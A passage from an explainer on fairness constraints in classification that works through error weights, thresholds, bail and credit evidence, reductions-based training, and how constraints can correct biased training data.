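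With c = 0.55, the best correction to the flags from the 0.5 threshold is to release a random quarter of the flagged people in A and flag a random quarter of the unflagged people in B. All four error rates become 37.5%, and the loss is 375. With the scores, the court could choose people near the threshold instead of choosing at random, and the loss would be 320.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the smallest loss of accuracy that any classifier could have under a fairness constraint, using only each person's probability and group. If both errors have equal weight and the constraint is equal positive prediction rates, the thresholds are 1/2 + λ/(2p) for one group and 1/2 − λ/(2p) for the other, where p is that group's share of the population. If the groups are the same size, the thresholds reach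 1 and 0 at λ = 1/2, so the search doesn't need to try larger values. A designer can compare a fair classifier with this estimate to see how much of its loss comes from the constraint and how much from a poor model.

### Tolerances on false negative rates

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose minimising weighted error while keeping the difference between groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance, such as five percentage points. They argue that this raises accuracy compared with requiring exactly equal rates and makes the choice of error costs explicit.

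The paper's formula doesn't do what the proposal describes, because it includes only the weighted false negatives. Flagging everyone would reduce these to zero in every group and satisfy any tolerance. The objective must also include the weighted false positives, as the paper's earlier formula for exact equality does.

With that correction, a tolerance of five points in the example leads to quite different decisions at different weights:

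| | Unconstrained | c = 0.55, tolerance of 5 points | c = 0.45, tolerance of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, A | 16.7% | 45% | 16.7% |
| False negative rate, B | 50% | 50% | 21.7% |
| Weighted loss | 300 | 314.2 | 314.2 |

At c = 0.55, the court releases more people in A and treats B as before. At c = 0.45, it detains more people in B and treats A as before. Exact equality would add 20 units to the loss, and the tolerance reduces that by 5.8. But the error weight determines which group's treatment changes, and people publicly debating the size of the tolerance could easily miss this.

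The benefit of a tolerance is a lower loss. Wu and colleagues also say that it helps guarantee a feasible solution, but exact equality was already feasible, since flagging everyone achieves it. They acknowledge that designers usually know which group will have the worse rate, so a five-point tolerance can amount to permission to leave that group five points worse off. Reversing the gap in that group's favour would invite a legal challenge as affirmative action.

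### Evidence from bail and credit

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward County data to estimate the losses caused by three fairness constraints. They trained their own model to predict violent reoffending within two years, using records of 3,377 black and white defendants. They then chose thresholds so that each rule detained 30% of the defendants.

| Constraint | Detainees who would otherwise be released | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
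|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates at the same number of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Without a constraint, the best rule detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not commit a violent offence, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

For this comparison, Corbett-Davies and colleagues set the detention rate at 30% because COMPAS scored that share of defendants as medium or high risk. They prove that every detention rate corresponds to some value of c, so their choice implies an error weight, which they don't report. The value of c that corresponds to a given rate also differs between constraints. A court that kept c fixed might respond to a constraint by detaining fewer people, as the court in the example does when it cuts its flags from 1,000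 to 733. The estimates therefore apply to a court with a fixed number of jail places. If the court in the example had to keep flagging 1,000 people, equal false positive rates would raise missed positives from 300 to 333, or by 11%.

These results also depend on the assumption that every violent crime is as harmful as any other, and every detention as harmful as any other. This matters if a constraint is meant to protect a group that detention harms more.

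"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" reports a similar comparison for lending, with about 300,000 credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. It does state a weight, based on the lender breaking even on applicants with an 18% risk of default. If default is the positive outcome, c = 0.18. The paper treats repayment as the positive outcome, so its ratio is reversed, at 82 to 18. The next table shows how much of the maximum profit the lender keeps under each rule.

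| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| The same risk threshold for every group | 100% |
| The same credit score cutoff for every group | 99.3% |
| Equal refusal rates among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

The top two rows differ because the same credit score meant a somewhat different risk in each group. The third row is what the paper calls equal opportunity, which requires equal false positive rates when default is the positive outcome. Equalized odds costs much more because it also requires equal approval rates across groups for people who will default.

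The weight of 0.18 reflects only the lender's profits, not the loan's value to the applicant. Someone who counted that value would use a higher c and approve riskier applicants, and the loss from imposing each constraint would also change.

### Training with changing weights

The threshold formulas require good estimates of risk. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, build the constraint into training instead, using any learning method that accepts a separate cost for each training example. They describe the procedure as a game between two players. One player chooses a classifier, and the other sets a multiplier for each constraint. In every round:

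1. The multipliers determine the cost of flagging and of not flagging each person in the training data.
2. The learning method finds the classifier with the lowest total cost.
3. The multipliers rise for constraints that the classifier violates and fall for those that it meets with room to spare.

For each prediction, the final classifier randomly picks one of the classifiers from all rounds. Agarwal and colleagues prove that its error is close to the lowest possible under the constraints if the learning method solves each round's problem exactly.

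For groups A and B with c = 0.55, the game would begin with λ = 0 and a threshold of 0.55 for both groups. The false positive rate is higher in A, so λ rises. When λ passes 50, the classifier stops flagging people in A who score 0.6, and the false positive rates become 20% in A and 16.7% in B. When λ passes 150, the classifier starts flagging everyone in B who scores 0.4. B's rate jumps to 46.7%, so λ falls. In the long run, λ hovers around 150, and the classifier flags the people in B who score 0.4 in about one round out of nine. Choosing a round at random therefore gives them the same one-in-nine chance of being flagged as in the exact solution.

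A large multiplier can make flagging a person whose true label is negative produce a lower loss than not flagging them. The learning method then treats that person as a positive example.

The procedure needs group membership during training but not for predictions. It works for criteria that compare rates among people with given outcomes, including equalized odds and equal accuracy. It doesn't work for calibration or equal predictive value, because these compare people with the same prediction, and that set of people changes with the classifier. Agarwal and colleagues minimise the ordinary error rate, but their results also cover the weighted loss.

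Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, make the link to error weights explicit. They show that the best constrained classifier also minimises an unconstrained loss in which a person with characteristics x has an error weight of

c + Q(x)

False positives have weight c + Q(x) and false negatives have weight 1 − c − Q(x). The adjustment Q(x) depends on the multipliers and on how likely the person is to belong to each combination of group and outcome. If the classifier can use group membership, the rule reduces to one threshold per group.

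Their result covers any number of groups, including combinations such as race and gender. They tested it with c = 0.5 on income data and on COMPAS. Training with the individual weights often gave a better trade-off than adjusting thresholds afterwards, especially on COMPAS. The number of combinations is a practical limit. Wu and colleagues estimate that religion, race, country of origin and sexual orientation alone could create more than a thousand subgroups, many too small for reliable estimates.

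### When a constraint improves accuracy

All these results on how much a constraint raises error assume that the data record outcomes correctly. If they don't, a constraint can lower the true error rate. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this in *Recovering from Biased Data* for a model of hiring or lending in which a positive is a qualified applicant and a flag is an acceptance. The data are accurate for an advantaged group but omit or mislabel some qualified people in a disadvantaged group.

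Suppose 90 applicants from the disadvantaged group look promising, and 60 of them are qualified. If two thirds of the qualified applicants are missing from the training data, 20 qualified and 30 unqualified people remain. A classifier that minimises errors on this data will reject all 90 applicants, although accepting them would be right twice as often as wrong.

Blum and Stangl's equal opportunity constraint requires equal false negative rates in both groups. Under this constraint, a classifier that rejects every applicant in the disadvantaged group must also reject every applicant in the advantaged group. If the advantaged group is three times as large, it has 270 promising applicants, of whom 180 are qualified. Rejecting the promising applicants in both groups would avoid 10 recorded errors in the disadvantaged group but add 90 in the advantaged group. The constrained classifier therefore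 accepts promising applicants from both groups, which is the best rule for the real population.

An error weight for the disadvantaged group could achieve the same result. Because only a third of the qualified applicants remain in the data, everyone's recorded odds of being qualified are a third of their true odds. Equal weights on the true outcomes (a cost ratio of 1) are therefore equivalent to a cost ratio of 1/3 on the recorded ones, or c = 0.25. Unlike the weight, the constraint doesn't require the designer to know how many qualified applicants are missing from the data.

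Blum and Stangl compare four corrections:

| Correction | Qualified people missing | Qualified people mislabelled | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false negative rates | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalized odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting qualified people in the disadvantaged group | Works | Works | Fails |
| Equal acceptance rates | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The method recovers the best rule under certain conditions. For equal false negative rates, it does so if the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best possible classifier is wrong about fewer than a third of people. If the data are too noisy or the disadvantaged group is too large, the method can produce a trivial classifier instead.

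Equalized odds fails when the data mislabel qualified people in the disadvantaged group as unqualified, because accepting one of them counts as a false positive. The best rule then appears to have a higher false positive rate in that group, so the constraint excludes it.

The proof also assumes that both groups have the same base rate and are equally hard to predict, and that the errors in the data affect qualified people at random. Groups A and B don't meet these conditions. Their false negative rates at a threshold of 0.5 are 16.7% and 50% even though the data are correct, so forcing the rates to be equal would only add errors. A designer can't tell from the recorded data which situation applies, because biased records can look just like a real difference in risk. Outside evidence can sometimes show which it is. Blum and Stangl cite offences that different groups appear to commit at similar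 rates but are arrested for at very different rates.
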